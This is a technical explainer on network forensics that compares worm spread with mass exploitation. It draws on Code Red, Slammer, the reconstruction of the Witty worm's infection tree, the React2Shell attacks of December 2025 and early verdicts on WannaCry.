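Code Red grew at about half the predicted rate. Moore and colleagues report both the 11 probes a second and the growth curve but do not discuss the difference. The worm's delays may account for much of it. If none of its 99 scanning threads received an answer, each would send one probe every 21 seconds, and the machine would send 4.7 a second. That gives *K* = 1.4, slightly below the fitted value. Real machines received some answers and so scanned faster. The fitted *K* corresponds to between 5 and 6 probes a second, which is between 4.7 and 11. Some vulnerable machines may also have been switched off or behind filters for part of the day, which would lower *K* even if the rate of 11 probes a second is correct.

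Other researchers have used quite different speeds for the same worm. Zou and colleagues (2006) use 358 probes a minute, or about 6 a second. With 360,000 machines this gives *K* = 1.8, which suggests that the speed was calculated from the growth curve. If so, it is not an independent check. Rohloff and Başar use 10,188 probes an hour, or 2.8 a second, which gives *K* = 0.83. A worm that slow would need about 15 hours to spread from one machine to half of 350,000, longer than the outbreak lasted.

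Slammer grew about 1.6 times faster than predicted. The published doubling time of 8.5 seconds seems close to the predicted 9.9, but it is probably 1 / *K*, which is longer than the doubling time. The undercount of victims is the most likely reason for the difference between predicted and observed growth. At 4,000 probes a second, a *K* of 7 a minute requires about 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is compatible with a minimum of 75,000. The Slammer accounts don't explain how the researchers obtained the average of 4,000, so it may also be too low, or may depend partly on the observed growth.

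The number of vulnerable machines is usually the weakest part of such a prediction. According to a survey that Zou and colleagues cite in their 2002 paper, about 6 million Windows web servers were running IIS at the end of June 2001. Treating all of them as vulnerable would have given a predicted *K* of 55 an hour, about thirty times the fitted rate. The count of actual victims gives a much better figure, but only after the outbreak is mostly over.

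Even so, both predictions came within about a factor of two of the fitted rates, although Slammer's growth rate was more than 200 times Code Red's. If a prediction were off by a factor of ten, a worm explanation would have to account for the gap, for example with targets chosen from a list or a second way of spreading. The agreement seen here would be unlikely if outsiders had broken into each machine separately.

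The growth rate is also hard to use as an early warning. Rohloff and Başar showed mathematically that a detector which only records probes to local addresses cannot recognise a worm quickly without also raising many false alarms, even under ideal conditions. There are few probes early in an outbreak, and ordinary background scanning hides them. Slammer had infected most of its victims before anyone could have collected enough data and fitted a curve.

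## Working out who infected whom: the Witty worm

A growth curve describes an outbreak as a whole, so it cannot show that any particular machine infected another. An *infection tree*, the record of which machine infected which, would show this. In a worm outbreak the tree has many levels, while in mass exploitation an outside attacker compromises every victim directly.

Investigators rarely have the data to draw such a tree. One of the few detailed attempts was for Witty, a worm that appeared at 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004 and infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005), Kumar, Paxson and Weaver combined a telescope's recordings with the worm's code and worked out what individual victims had done, including sending packets that never reached the telescope.

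Witty attacked security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS) that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. When one of these products received a packet that looked like a message from the chat program ICQ, it copied the packet into a memory buffer that could be too small. A single UDP packet could therefore infect a machine, as with Slammer.

Every victim then repeated the same cycle. The worm seeded its random number generator with the milliseconds since the machine had started. It sent 20,000 copies of itself to random addresses and then chose a disk number from 0 to 7 at random. If the machine had a disk with that number, the worm overwrote part of it and took a new seed from the clock. Otherwise it sent another 20,000 copies without changing the seed.

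### One packet gives away the generator

Like Slammer, Witty computed each number in its sequence from the one before, but its author used a correct value (2,531,011) for the constant added at each step. The generator therefore produces every 32-bit number once before it repeats. It can also run backwards, so anyone who knows one complete number can calculate all the others in the sequence.

Witty never put a complete number into a packet, but it used parts of four consecutive numbers each time.

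| Number | What the worm used it for | What a recorded packet reveals |
|---|---|---|
| First | First half of the target address | Upper 16 bits |
| Second | Second half of the target address | Upper 16 bits |
| Third | Destination port | Upper 16 bits |
| Fourth | Packet length (768 plus a number from 0 to 511) | Upper 9 bits |

The packet thus reveals half of the first number and leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities for the other half. Kumar and colleagues tried them all. For each one, they computed the next number in the sequence and compared its upper half with the second half of the target address. The correct candidate always passes this test, and each wrong one has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so about two candidates should remain, which matches the average they found. They then computed the third number and compared it with the port, which always left one candidate.

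### From one packet to all of them

Once the researchers knew the generator's state for two packets from the same machine, they could run the generator from one state to the other and count the steps. Witty used four numbers per packet, so 4,000 steps meant the machine had sent about 1,000 packets, of which a /8 telescope would have received about four. The researchers could also work out the speed of the machine's connection from the count, because Witty sent packets as fast as the connection allowed. About half of the victims had 100-megabit-a-second connections, and about a quarter had 10-megabit ones.

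To list every packet, the researchers also needed each seed. The worm's attempts to open a disk helped, because each one used up an extra number. If the number of steps between two recorded packets was a multiple of four, the worm had not tried to open a disk in between. If it was one more than a multiple of four, the worm had tried and failed. If the researchers could not get from one state to the other within 300,000 steps, the worm had probably taken a new seed.

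The first attempt always comes 20,000 packets, or 80,000 numbers, after a new seed. When that attempt failed, the researchers knew which two recorded packets it fell between. Moving that interval back 80,000 steps gave a range that had to contain the seed. Later failed attempts narrowed the range, but hundreds or thousands of candidate seeds could remain.

The researchers used elapsed time to identify the correct seeds among the candidates. Each seed was a count of milliseconds since the machine had started, so if a machine took new seeds ten minutes apart, the second had to be about 600,000 larger than the first. Over many changes of seed, only the true values kept matching the elapsed time. With the seeds, the researchers could reproduce every packet a victim had sent and work out when 784 of the victims had last started up. The method worked only for machines that had sent the telescope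 enough packets.

### Matching packets to new victims

Suppose a machine first appears at the telescope at 05:00:30. The researchers search the reconstructed lists for a victim that sent a packet to that machine's address in the preceding ten seconds. That victim is the likely infector.

Ten seconds is long enough for most of Witty's victims to reach the telescope. Witty's packets averaged 1,070 bytes, so a machine with a 10-megabit connection sent about 1,170 a second and reached a /8 telescope after about 0.2 seconds on average. A machine with a 128-kilobit connection would have needed about 17 seconds, so this test could miss the infectors of slow machines.

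Two victims might also have sent a packet to the same address within the ten seconds, leaving the infector uncertain. At the worm's peak, the telescope recorded about 11,000 packets a second and lost about 30% of those sent to it, so about 11,000 / 0.7, or 15,700, were sent to it each second. Because the telescope covered one address in 256, the worm was sending about 4 million packets a second in total, or 40 million in ten seconds. With those packets spread over 4.3 billion addresses, the chance of a second packet reaching a given address was about 1%. The chance was smaller earlier in the outbreak, when the worm sent fewer packets.

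Kumar and colleagues then looked at packets sent from one victim to another and measured how long afterwards the target first appeared at the telescope. The delays peaked sharply between zero and ten seconds. If the victims had played no part in one another's infections, no particular delay should have stood out. The peak is much more direct evidence of a worm than a growth curve, because it links individual packets to individual infections. The researchers did not publish a complete infection tree and left that to later work.

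A mistake by the worm's author provided more evidence that the victims' own packets spread the infection. A textbook by Donald Knuth recommends using only the upper bits of numbers from a generator like Witty's because they are more random, so the author built each address from the upper halves of two numbers. As a result, the worm could never produce 431,554,560 of the possible addresses, about 10%, and it produced an equal number twice in each full cycle. Of the victims Witty infected within 75 minutes, half of those at the doubled addresses were infected in the first 1,000 seconds, compared with about a third of those at ordinary addresses. An attacker using a different program would have had no reason to reach the doubled addresses sooner.

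### Patient zero

One source of Witty packets did not follow the generator's sequence. The second half of every address it probed repeated the first, as in 10.9.10.9, and its packets were all the same length. It appeared near the start of the recording but not before the worm began to spread, so it was not an earlier scanner. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was probably *patient zero*, the machine from which somebody started the outbreak, and that it was running a separate, badly tested program to launch the worm. The address belonged to a European internet provider for home customers, and the researchers passed it to law enforcement.

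As far as the researchers knew, nobody had identified patient zero in a major worm outbreak before. Identifying patient zero does not identify the worm's author, who may have used somebody else's compromised computer.

Moore and colleagues had a different kind of evidence about Code Red's origin. The first three machines they recorded were missing from the worm's fixed target list, so they believed its author had broken into those machines and planted the worm there. The machines appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, in southern China, but the researchers found no evidence that Chinese hackers had developed or released the worm.

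These three machines ran the ordinary worm and differed from other victims only in their addresses. A server that receives traffic at one address and sends it from another could also seem to be missing from the list. It would be a strange coincidence if the first three victims were all such servers, but Witty's launching program is still the stronger evidence, because no ordinary victim would have been running it.

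### The first ten seconds

Researchers at CAIDA counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds of the Witty outbreak and 160 after 30 seconds. They put the probability that a single copy of the worm could infect 110 machines in ten seconds at less than 1 in 10^607.

The random-scanning model gives a similar result. A machine with a 100-megabit connection sent about 11,700 packets a second, so with 12,000 vulnerable machines on the internet, it would have found one about every 31 seconds. After ten seconds, one would expect one or two infected machines.

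Kumar and colleagues found that most of the early victims were at one US military site. They traced 135 infected machines with addresses in a single /16 to the site, and 110 of these appeared at the telescope within ten seconds. The machines had all started up 29 days before the outbreak, perhaps after a site-wide upgrade. A group of 81 machines at an educational institution had also restarted together, but they appeared at the telescope one by one throughout the outbreak, so shared administration alone could not explain the burst.

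The researchers considered three explanations.

- **Passive monitoring.** Some ISS products inspected all the traffic on a network link, including packets addressed to other machines. A single packet to any address on that link could infect them, so they would catch the worm much sooner than an ordinary computer. The researchers rejected this explanation because, for many of the military machines, no victim had sent a packet to any address in their /16 before they began scanning themselves.
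- **Prior control.** The attacker might already have taken over the machines and started the worm on each of them. But they ran the complete Witty program, including the disk-writing cycle, unlike patient zero. This is fairly weak evidence, because an attacker who controlled the machines could have started the ordinary worm on them.
- **A hit-list.** The attacker might have known which machines were vulnerable and sent the worm to them first.

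The researchers settled on the hit-list explanation. Twelve of the machines that appeared in the first ten seconds had addresses that the worm's generator could never produce, which seemed to support this. Patient zero's random probes went to addresses whose two halves were the same, and no victim had such an address, so those probes did not seem to have infected anyone. The researchers inferred that patient zero had first worked through a list. They also speculated that the worm's author was an ISS insider who knew which customers had installed the software.

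### The sensors that listened to whole networks

Ten years after the outbreak, Robert Graham challenged the hit-list explanation in Errata Security's *Witty Worm* (2014). Graham had a stake in the question because he had created BlackICE, one of the vulnerable products, and the hit-list theory had cast suspicion on his colleagues at ISS. In Errata Security's *Witty 10 Years Later* (2014), he accepts blame for the flaw because he reviewed the faulty code.

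According to Graham, the military machines were sensors that the US Army used to monitor its networks for intrusions. Their addresses came from a block belonging to Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona, because the unit there managed them. But the sensors were located at many bases and inspected the traffic of far larger blocks. By his calculation, 90% of sensors that each monitored 4,096 addresses would have been infected within 8.5 seconds. The worm would then not have needed a list of targets to infect 110 victims in ten seconds.

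This also answers the main argument against passive monitoring. The 2005 researchers had looked for packets sent to the /16 that contained the sensors' own addresses, but the sensors were monitoring other networks. Patient zero's strange probes are no longer a problem either, because every /16 contains exactly one address whose halves match. A sensor monitoring a whole /16 could have caught the worm from patient zero without having such an address itself.

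Graham supported his explanation with a separate way of building an infection tree. Patient zero sent only the worm's 647 bytes of code, but the worm's copies sent packets of at least 768 bytes. Each machine that patient zero infected directly therefore filled at least 121 bytes with whatever was in its memory. Its victims received those bytes with the worm and passed them on, because their packets also had to be at least 768 bytes long. The leftover bytes identify which directly infected machine a copy descends from, and the number of different versions shows how many machines patient zero infected directly.

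Graham found two versions, but a hit-list of 100 machines should have left about 100. A machine that sent a longer packet than the one that infected it added leftover bytes of its own, which he used to trace later generations. The worm passed through four generations in the first third of a second. About 95% of the later infections descended from one of the two original victims, and 80% descended from a single machine in the third generation.

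The method can misplace machines, because a short packet cuts off the most recent additions and makes some machines appear closer to the root of the tree than they were. In principle the attacker could also have forged the leftover bytes, and Graham lacked the data on the Army's sensors he needed to rule this out. But anyone with a full recording of the outbreak can repeat his count, and a forger would have had to plan for an analysis that nobody had yet tried. The evidence that two machines were infected directly is much stronger than the evidence for a list of about a hundred. Paxson later acknowledged that the sensor deployment had indeed been huge.

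Graham writes that the mistake convinced the Army it had been the target, that he had little success in changing its mind, and that many in the military still believed this in 2014. The calculation that 110 infections in ten seconds were impossible was correct for machines the worm could reach at only one address each. The researchers knew that some victims could be reached in other ways, but underestimated how many addresses those machines were listening to.

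### What the recordings missed

The San Diego telescope, which supplied most of the data, had an incoming connection of 100 megabits a second, and Witty filled it. After about 800 seconds, the number of recorded packets levelled off at 11,000 a second, although the worm was still sending more. Kumar and colleagues could measure the loss because they knew each victim's true sending speed. Even packets from the best-connected machines arrived at only about 70% of the expected rate. They found no such loss in the first 600 seconds, so the evidence about the worm's start was intact.

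They also compared San Diego's data with recordings from a telescope at the University of Wisconsin. The two agreed closely on the speed of each victim's connection, which the researchers had calculated from the generator's state, but disagreed on how much of the traffic arrived. The researchers grouped fast victims into 900 internet domains and corrected for losses at the telescopes. After this correction, San Diego received more from 423 domains and Wisconsin more from 448, and the two estimates were within 5% of each other for only 29. San Diego had an advantage with American universities, for example, because it was connected to a fast research network. An investigator who relied on packet counts from one telescope could therefore misjudge which victims were most active.

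Kumar and colleagues note that a worm that generated its random numbers with a cryptographic routine and a well-chosen key would greatly resist this kind of analysis. They expected most worm writers to keep using simple routines, which take up little space and are hard enough to get right. Wei and Mirkovic (2008) add in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics* that somebody must first obtain the worm's code and take it apart, which takes time, and that the results may be wrong if the telescope loses many packets or fails.

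Wei and Mirkovic propose a quicker way to correct for congestion that does not need the worm's code. They assume that each victim scans at a constant speed, so if packets from the earliest victims start to arrive less often, congestion must be the cause. Later victims whose traffic takes the same route probably suffer the same loss. This gives better estimates of how many machines are infected and how fast they scan, but not of who infected whom.

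### Using only the order of first appearance

An investigator without the code can still list the infected machines in the order they first reached a telescope. Rajab, Monrose and Terzis (2005), in *Worm evolution tracking via timing analysis*, tested how closely this order matches the true order of infection. They report that the method can identify a few hundred of the first victims, possibly including patient zero, with more than 80% accuracy, but it does not identify which machine infected which.

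The formulas for a telescope's expected wait and for a worm's growth show why the method works only early on. A telescope with *n* addresses needs 2^32 / (*n* × *r*) seconds on average to record a new victim that sends *r* probes a second. If *I* machines out of *N* vulnerable ones are infected, the next infection takes about 2^32 / (*r* × *I* × (*N* − *I*)) seconds. The order becomes unreliable as the two times approach each other, and they are equal when

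*I* × (*N* − *I*) = *n*

The order in which a telescope first sees infected hosts becomes unreliable as the average time between new infections falls toward the average time the telescope takes to detect a new host. Both times shrink in proportion to scanning speed, so a faster worm is no harder to follow. For a worm with 12,000 vulnerable machines, the two times become equal at about 1,600 infections with a /8 telescope, and the order starts to go wrong well before that. With a /16, they become equal at the fifth or sixth infection. Rajab, in *Network Forensics and Next Generation Internet Attacks*, therefore calls the view from a /16 "completely useless". With Code Red's 360,000 vulnerable machines, the times would become equal at about 47 infections even with a /8.

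Differences in scanning speed cause another problem, because a slow machine appears late even if the worm infected it early. An attacker could exploit this by making patient zero scan slowly. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010) suggests correcting for this with the average time between a machine's recorded probes. If a machine's probes reach the telescope once a minute on average, it probably started scanning about a minute before its first recorded probe.

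Suppose that a machine whose probes arrive every minute on average first appears at 12:01:00, and one whose probes arrive every second first appears at 12:00:30. The fast machine seems to have been infected first. The correction subtracts each machine's average gap between probes, which puts the slow machine's infection at 12:00:00 and the fast machine's at 12:00:29, reversing the order. Over many probes, the correction nearly halves the mean squared error of the estimated infection times, because it removes the systematic delay but not the random part. It assumes that no packets are lost and that each machine scans at a constant speed, but congestion from a worm like Witty causes packet loss.

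Rajab and colleagues also used the gaps between first appearances to detect a hit-list. In a simulation with a list of 100 machines, the pattern of gaps changed once the worm reached the end of the list. They found a similar change in the Witty data after about 80 machines, 80% of which had addresses in one /16. Given Graham's evidence, the change probably marks when Witty had infected most of the large sensors and started to spread among ordinary computers. The test can detect an unusually fast first batch, but it cannot distinguish a prepared list from a group of machines that were easy to hit.

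### Tracing traffic backwards

Within one organisation, investigators may have records of which machine contacted which, and when. In *Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks*, Xie, Sekar and colleagues use such records to search for an outbreak's origin without knowing anything about the worm's code.

A "random moonwalk" starts from an arbitrary connection, such as one from machine F to machine H. The program picks at random one of the connections that reached F shortly before and moves back to the machine that sent it. It repeats this step until it finds no earlier connection, then starts another walk from a different connection. After many walks, it counts how often each connection came up. Ordinary traffic leads the walks in many directions, but the branches of an infection tree all lead back to the same few early infections, so the connections that caused those infections come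 up most often.

The method depends on the tree having many branches. If an outsider had attacked each machine separately, the walks would have few early connections between victims to meet at, and the most frequent connections would probably show no common origin inside the network.

Rajab points out that the method requires someone to log contacts throughout the network, that it can reconstruct an outbreak only locally, and that its results depend on careful choices, such as how far back in time each step may go. To follow a worm that came from outside, investigators would also need records from other organisations, few of which want to share them. *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, by Xie, Sekar and colleagues, addresses this with a system that lets separately run networks search for the origin together. Any two networks exchange only records of traffic that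 both have already seen, so neither learns anything new about the other's private traffic.

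## Recognising many separate attackers: the React2Shell flaw

Mass exploitation produces no infection tree, but investigators rarely have the data to draw one for a worm either. To identify mass exploitation, they therefore need positive evidence that different people carried out the break-ins. Attacks on the React2Shell flaw in December 2025 left a lot of this evidence, but also showed several ways to miscount the attackers.

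React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) was a flaw in React Server Components, part of a widely used set of tools for building websites. It let anyone run their own code on an affected server by sending a single web request, without logging in. Lachlan Davidson reported it privately to React's maintainers at Meta on 29 November, and they published it with a fix on 3 December. Next.js, a popular website framework, included the flawed code.

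Default installations were vulnerable, and according to Microsoft the published exploits worked almost every time. Decipher's *Broad Exploit Activity Targets React2Shell Flaw* (2025) cites Censys data showing more than 250,000 exposed machines running vulnerable versions. Many people therefore learned of an easy target on the same day, and one would expect some of them to attack it independently.

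### What sensors across the internet recorded

Singh and colleagues followed the attacks through December with their two active telescopes, which had 511 and 124 addresses. They counted a request only if it contained three features that the exploit needs and that do not appear together in normal React traffic.

Neither telescope received such a request before 5 December. The first arrived at 00:26 UTC that day from an address in the Netherlands, which reached the smaller telescope five minutes later. The only other source on the first day was in Poland. The two addresses belonged to different networks, and the researchers inferred that their operators were not working together. This is plausible but weakly supported, since one person can rent servers from two companies.

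By the end of the month, 735 addresses on 239 separately run networks had attacked the larger telescope, and the smaller one had recorded 43 others. The cumulative number of sources grew steadily, then faster in the third week, which could be mistaken for the accelerating spread of a worm. The number of networks levelled off earlier, so most of the new addresses belonged to providers the telescope had already recorded. The researchers concluded that the attackers kept using the same providers. But a worm could have left the same pattern, because many vulnerable web servers are also hosted by a few large companies.

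A few sources made a large share of the connections. The median source contacted 32 of the 511 addresses, while the Dutch source contacted all of them and made 169,301 connections over the month, roughly a sixth of the total. Bulgaria ranked fourth among source countries because of one source.

The telescopes also missed the first attacks. Cloudflare records attacks on real servers because it relays visitors' requests to its customers' websites. Its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and exploitation within hours of publication on 3 December. Some of these early attackers had found servers with signs of React through search services that index internet-connected machines. They left out Chinese addresses and probed networks in Taiwan, Vietnam and Japan most heavily. Telescopes miss attackers who work from such lists, so the first telescope records show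 only when broad scanning began. SecurityWeek also dates the first attacks to 3 December. It reports that Amazon's cloud division named two Chinese groups behind early attacks and that Google observed five groups linked to China.

The rate at which new sources appeared is better evidence against a worm, because a worm with plenty of targets left speeds up as it spreads. GreyNoise's *Weekly Intelligence Brief* (2025) counted 362 attacking addresses by 8 December, with 10 to 15 new ones appearing each hour. GreyNoise's *React2Shell Update* (2026) gives a total of 8,163 by 7 January. That is 7,801 more in 30 days, or about 11 an hour, which is close to the initial rate. If 362 infected machines had been infecting 10 to 15 others an hour, 8,163 would have been infecting between 225 and 340 an hour. The later total may cover more sensors, and an average can hide bursts, but neither is likely to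 hide a twentyfold increase.

### One server, several intruders

Some of the best evidence of separate attackers comes from one organisation's web server. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, from Japan's computer incident response centre, JPCERT/CC, lists what appeared on that server over about 52 hours.

| Time in Japan | What appeared on the server |
|---|---|
| 5 December, 15:52 | A coin miner (a program that uses the machine's processor to earn cryptocurrency) and the script that downloads it |
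| 6 December, 07:28 | A second copy of the miner script |
| 6 December, 09:53, 10:09 and 11:00 | HISONIC, a backdoor |
| 6 December, 15:00 | Global Socket, an open-source remote access tool, running every hour |
| 6 December, 19:31 | SNOWLIGHT, a downloader, and CrossC2, a remote control program |
| 7 December, 12:24 | A coin miner again |
| 7 December, 16:51 | A scheduled task that ran an unknown file every minute |
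| 7 December, 19:46 | A warning on the website, in four languages, to repair the flaw |

The organisation learned of the break-ins at 22:15 on 7 December, after a user of the site reported the warning. The same kind of warning appeared on other websites in Japan and abroad.

A worm copies the same program to every machine, apart from any changes its author makes. The tools on this server had little in common, and some of their purposes conflicted. A miner keeps the processor busy, which may alert the owner, but someone who installs a backdoor usually wants to stay unnoticed. Whoever posted the warning told the owner about the flaw, which put everyone else's access at risk. One person could have done all this, but would have had no obvious reason to. JPCERT/CC also reports that other analysts had linked SNOWLIGHT and HISONIC to two different groups, tracked as UNC5174 and UNC6603.

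The number of tools is still a poor estimate of the number of intruders. SNOWLIGHT and CrossC2 arrived together, so they probably came from one attacker. The second miner script had the same name as the first with ".1" added, which is how the download program wget names a file when the original is already there. Those two entries therefore probably belong to one campaign that hit the server twice. A cautious count is at least three parties, one each for the miners, the backdoors and the warning. The backdoors may well have come from two or three attackers, but the timeline alone can't show this.

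The server's access logs contained suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses between 5 and 7 December. The logs did not keep the contents of the requests, so JPCERT/CC judged them by the requested page, the client program's stated name and the size of the reply. Investigators therefore could not match a particular request to a particular tool. One intruder might, for example, have used the flaw to break in and then sold access to another who never used it. Separate break-ins are the simpler explanation, though, because so many addresses sent suspicious requests.

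Reports covering more victims are consistent with the evidence from that one server. Microsoft identified several hundred compromised machines at many organisations, and the malware included several kinds of remote control program, a downloader and coin miners. GreyNoise recorded attempts to install miners, open remote command lines and plant login keys coming from different addresses, all attacking the same flaw.

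### Counting attackers, not addresses

The requests varied much less than the tools. Most early attackers copied exploit code that researchers had published, and GreyNoise found 97 addresses using the same series of steps. Anyone could download that code, so the shared steps did not show that one attacker was responsible. The same client fingerprints (patterns in how a program formats its connections and requests) also appeared in unrelated address ranges, which suggests that separate operators were using the same kits. An investigator who groups attacks by the form of the request can mistake many attackers for one.

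Counting addresses can lead to the opposite mistake, overstating the number of attackers. GreyNoise first saw nearly half of the early attacking addresses in December itself, and attributes this to attackers who quickly switch between rented servers and proxies (machines that relay other people's traffic). One attacker may therefore account for dozens of addresses. Counting distinct payloads, the commands an attacker tries to run on the server, has the same problem. GreyNoise had recorded more than 70,000 of them by 7 January, but many attackers first tested a server by making it multiply two numbers, and they changed the numbers between attempts. Each such test counts as a new payload, even if one script generated them all.

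The servers that payloads refer to are more useful. Payloads often contain a command to download a program from a particular address, and somebody has to control that address or at least have placed a file there. Singh and colleagues extracted these addresses from the recorded requests. Of the traffic that named a server, 62.6% pointed to the Netherlands and about 90% to a small group of countries. They list the servers by the country the attacks came from, for seven of the ten busiest source countries. The lists have 40 entries in total, some of which may be the same server counted twice. Hundreds of addresses were attacking, so the smaller number of servers suggests that there were fewer operators than attacking addresses.

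This does not show that there were 40 attackers, though. The percentages measure traffic, so a few very active scanners that name the same server in every request could produce most of the concentration. The sources in Bulgaria, Switzerland and Russia, three of the ten busiest countries, named no server that the researchers could identify. A single operator may also use several servers. In the first days, GreyNoise recorded requests that fetched a miner script from three locations. The script had the same name each time, and so did the script on the Japanese server. Either one operator had several download sites or several operators were using the same script.

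Two months after publication, GreyNoise (2026) recorded 1,419,718 attempts between 26 January and 2 February. One address made 34% of them, another made 22%, and 1,081 others made the rest. Attempts from the first address tried to make the victim open a command line directly back to it. Attempts from the second tried to make the victim download a coin miner from two servers that held identical files. The two addresses also used different client programs. These differences suggest two operators, but GreyNoise considered it unclear whether they were separate or one attacker had divided up the work. The attempt counts also don't show how many attackers there were, since the other 1,081 addresses could belong to a handful of people or to hundreds.

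Evidence from an attacker's own systems can show that the same group attacked some of the victims. Cisco Talos describes one group that used React2Shell to break into at least 766 machines and steal passwords and keys with an automated tool. The tool sent the stolen data to a control server, where a web page displayed it with statistics on the victims. Without the evidence from that server, the break-ins might have looked like the work of many people. Mass exploitation by many attackers can therefore include single operations with hundreds of victims each, so it makes sense to group victims by where their data went before counting attackers.

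### Tests that look like attacks

Some of the people sending exploits were not criminals. Researchers scan the internet to count vulnerable machines, companies test their own servers, and some organisations hire "red teams" to attack them as a real intruder would. Microsoft reports that most of the successful exploits it detected came from red-team assessments.

Exploitation attempts are even harder to interpret. Cloudflare recorded 582 million requests that matched its rules for the flaw between 3 and 11 December, from an average of 3,598 addresses an hour. Four of the ten most common client names referred to a security team or to Assetnote, a security scanner. But the sender of a request can choose any client name, and the Assetnote scanner is openly available, so criminals could have sent some of these requests.

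The payloads help to some extent. Of the 362 addresses in GreyNoise's count of 8 December, 210 sent nothing that could be analysed. Of 97 samples it examined in detail, 49 included a multiplication test. GreyNoise thinks sources that sent only such tests were probably researchers, people seeking rewards for reporting flaws, or scanning services. But attackers also need to know whether an exploit works. Another group of sources, apparently hidden behind private relay services, tested servers first and then attacked only some of them. A harmless first request can't be classified without knowing what the same source did next, and sometimes not even then, because an attacker may return from a different address.

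This also affects the comparison with a worm. If many of the sources are researchers, the number of addresses will jump soon after publication even if few criminals are involved. It may then fall when the researchers finish, which could be mistaken for an outbreak running out of victims.

### Infected machines among the attackers

Some of the attacking machines had themselves been compromised, though not necessarily through React2Shell. Decipher reported that by 9 December Bob Rudis of GreyNoise was describing a "slow migration" of the exploit into Mirai and other botnet kits.

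A coin miner and a botnet client on the same server need not mean two attackers, because one operator may install both. RondoDox, a botnet that had been attacking websites and household devices since the spring, is a documented example. Its operators scanned for vulnerable servers between 8 and 16 December and began to install malware on the 13th, according to SecurityWeek. They installed a coin miner, a program that loaded the botnet's software and checked that it was still running, and a variant of Mirai (The Hacker News, 2026).

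RondoDox also removed competing malware from the machines it took over. This can destroy evidence of earlier attackers, so an investigator who arrives late may find only one set of tools on a server that several people had broken into. Evidence was also lost on the Japanese server, where somebody had deleted the unknown file before the investigators could examine it.

GreyNoise also reported on 8 December that 561 servers "already compromised through Next.js vulnerabilities" were attacking its sensors. The analysts compared the attacking addresses with a Censys search for machines running Next.js or related software. A match shows that an address hosted such software, but not that anyone had broken in, or how. Many of the servers had probably been compromised, though, because they were doing things like guessing Telnet passwords and probing for old router flaws, which an ordinary web server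 has no reason to do.

Even if all 561 were victims of React2Shell, that would not show that the exploit was spreading by itself. In a worm outbreak, most of them would have been sending out the exploit that had infected them. But only 362 addresses had tried React2Shell against the sensors by then, so at least 199 of the 561 were attacking something else. The new victims were behaving like other bots, probably on an operator's orders.

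The campaign of a group called TeamPCP came closer to that. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) analyses the scripts that the group installed on compromised cloud servers. One script searched for websites with the React2Shell flaw, attacked them, stole passwords and keys, and then tried to install further software. It ran as a service that restarted after a reboot. The analysis gives the number of a different Next.js flaw, but it names React2Shell and describes an attack that fits it. The compromised servers were therefore sending out an exploit that the group also used to break in.

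The spread of TeamPCP's campaign probably depended on the operator, as with Mirai, although The Hacker News (2026) repeats the description of it as "worm-driven". The scanning script got its targets from a central server, and new victims downloaded the malware from the group's own servers. The campaign peaked around 25 December, after the larger Indian telescope had recorded its busiest day on the 19th. The campaign therefore cannot account for the first weeks of attacks, although its scanners may have kept the numbers high afterwards.

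The share of the traffic that came from infected machines remains unknown. Researchers could recognise Mirai's victims by the kind of device, because an outside attacker would hardly scan from thousands of cameras. That test works badly for React2Shell, because rented and hijacked servers can be at the same cloud provider and the address alone does not distinguish them. More than a third of the attacks that GreyNoise recorded up to early January came from Amazon's cloud, where an attacker can rent a server in minutes. Morag found that 97% of the servers TeamPCP compromised were on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

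### Checks for separate attackers

An investigator who suspects mass exploitation can run four checks. They are most useful together, because a worm or a single busy operator can pass any one of them.

- Compare what the intruders installed, because people who share a published exploit will send nearly identical requests. Tools with conflicting purposes on one machine, or different tools on similar machines, point to separate attackers. Before counting, group the tools that arrived together or contact the same server. If there is only one set of tools, look for signs that somebody removed others.

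- Compare the first attacks with the date of publication. Several unrelated tools appearing within hours or days of a disclosure are what one would expect from people who all learned of the flaw at once. The date alone is not enough, since Code Red also followed the publication of its flaw, by about a month. Use logs from real servers for this as well as telescope data, which would have put the start of the React2Shell attacks two days too late.

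- Find out whether the attacking machines could have been victims. A machine that never ran the flawed software cannot have caught a worm that spreads only through that flaw. Internet-wide survey data from before the attacks is best, because an intruder may close or change services after breaking in. If most sources never ran the software, attackers must have been using machines of their own or an older botnet.

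- Look for the same exploit in the outgoing traffic of several compromised machines, and keep looking for at least a few days in case the program lies dormant. Finding none on any of them is strong evidence against a worm. If some do send it, as TeamPCP's victims did, check when this began and who supplied the program and the targets. Attacks that started weeks after the first break-ins cannot have caused them.

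## Mixed outbreaks and wrong first verdicts

Investigators usually have to name a cause before they can finish checks like these, because the owners of the machines want to know at once what to block or switch off. Some early answers in large outbreaks since 2017 were wrong. In other cases two explanations were right, each for a different group of victims.

### WannaCry and the e-mails nobody could find

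WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom, broke out on 12 May 2017 and within days had hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to Sophos' *WannaCry* (2017). Ransomware often arrived by e-mail, in an attachment or link that somebody had to open. On the first day, Rapid7 (2017) thought WannaCry was probably spreading through such e-mails as well as directly over networks. According to an FBI alert summarised by Recorded Future, it entered each network through either deceptive e-mails or compromised remote desktop logins. An organisation that believed e-mail was the route would have warned its staff about attachments, when it needed to install a patch and block a port.

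The security company Malwarebytes made the same assumption. McNeil writes in *How did the WannaCry ransomworm spread?* that the company's staff spent the whole weekend searching its e-mail records for the message that had carried WannaCry, and found none. The mistake was easy to make because the Necurs botnet was sending out large amounts of e-mail with a different ransomware program, Jaff, at about the same time.

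SophosLabs found no trace of the mail program Outlook in the infections it studied, only a compromised part of SMB, the system Windows computers use to share files. Microsoft had released a fix for a flaw in SMB on 14 March. An exploit for that flaw, called EternalBlue and allegedly written by the US National Security Agency, had since leaked.

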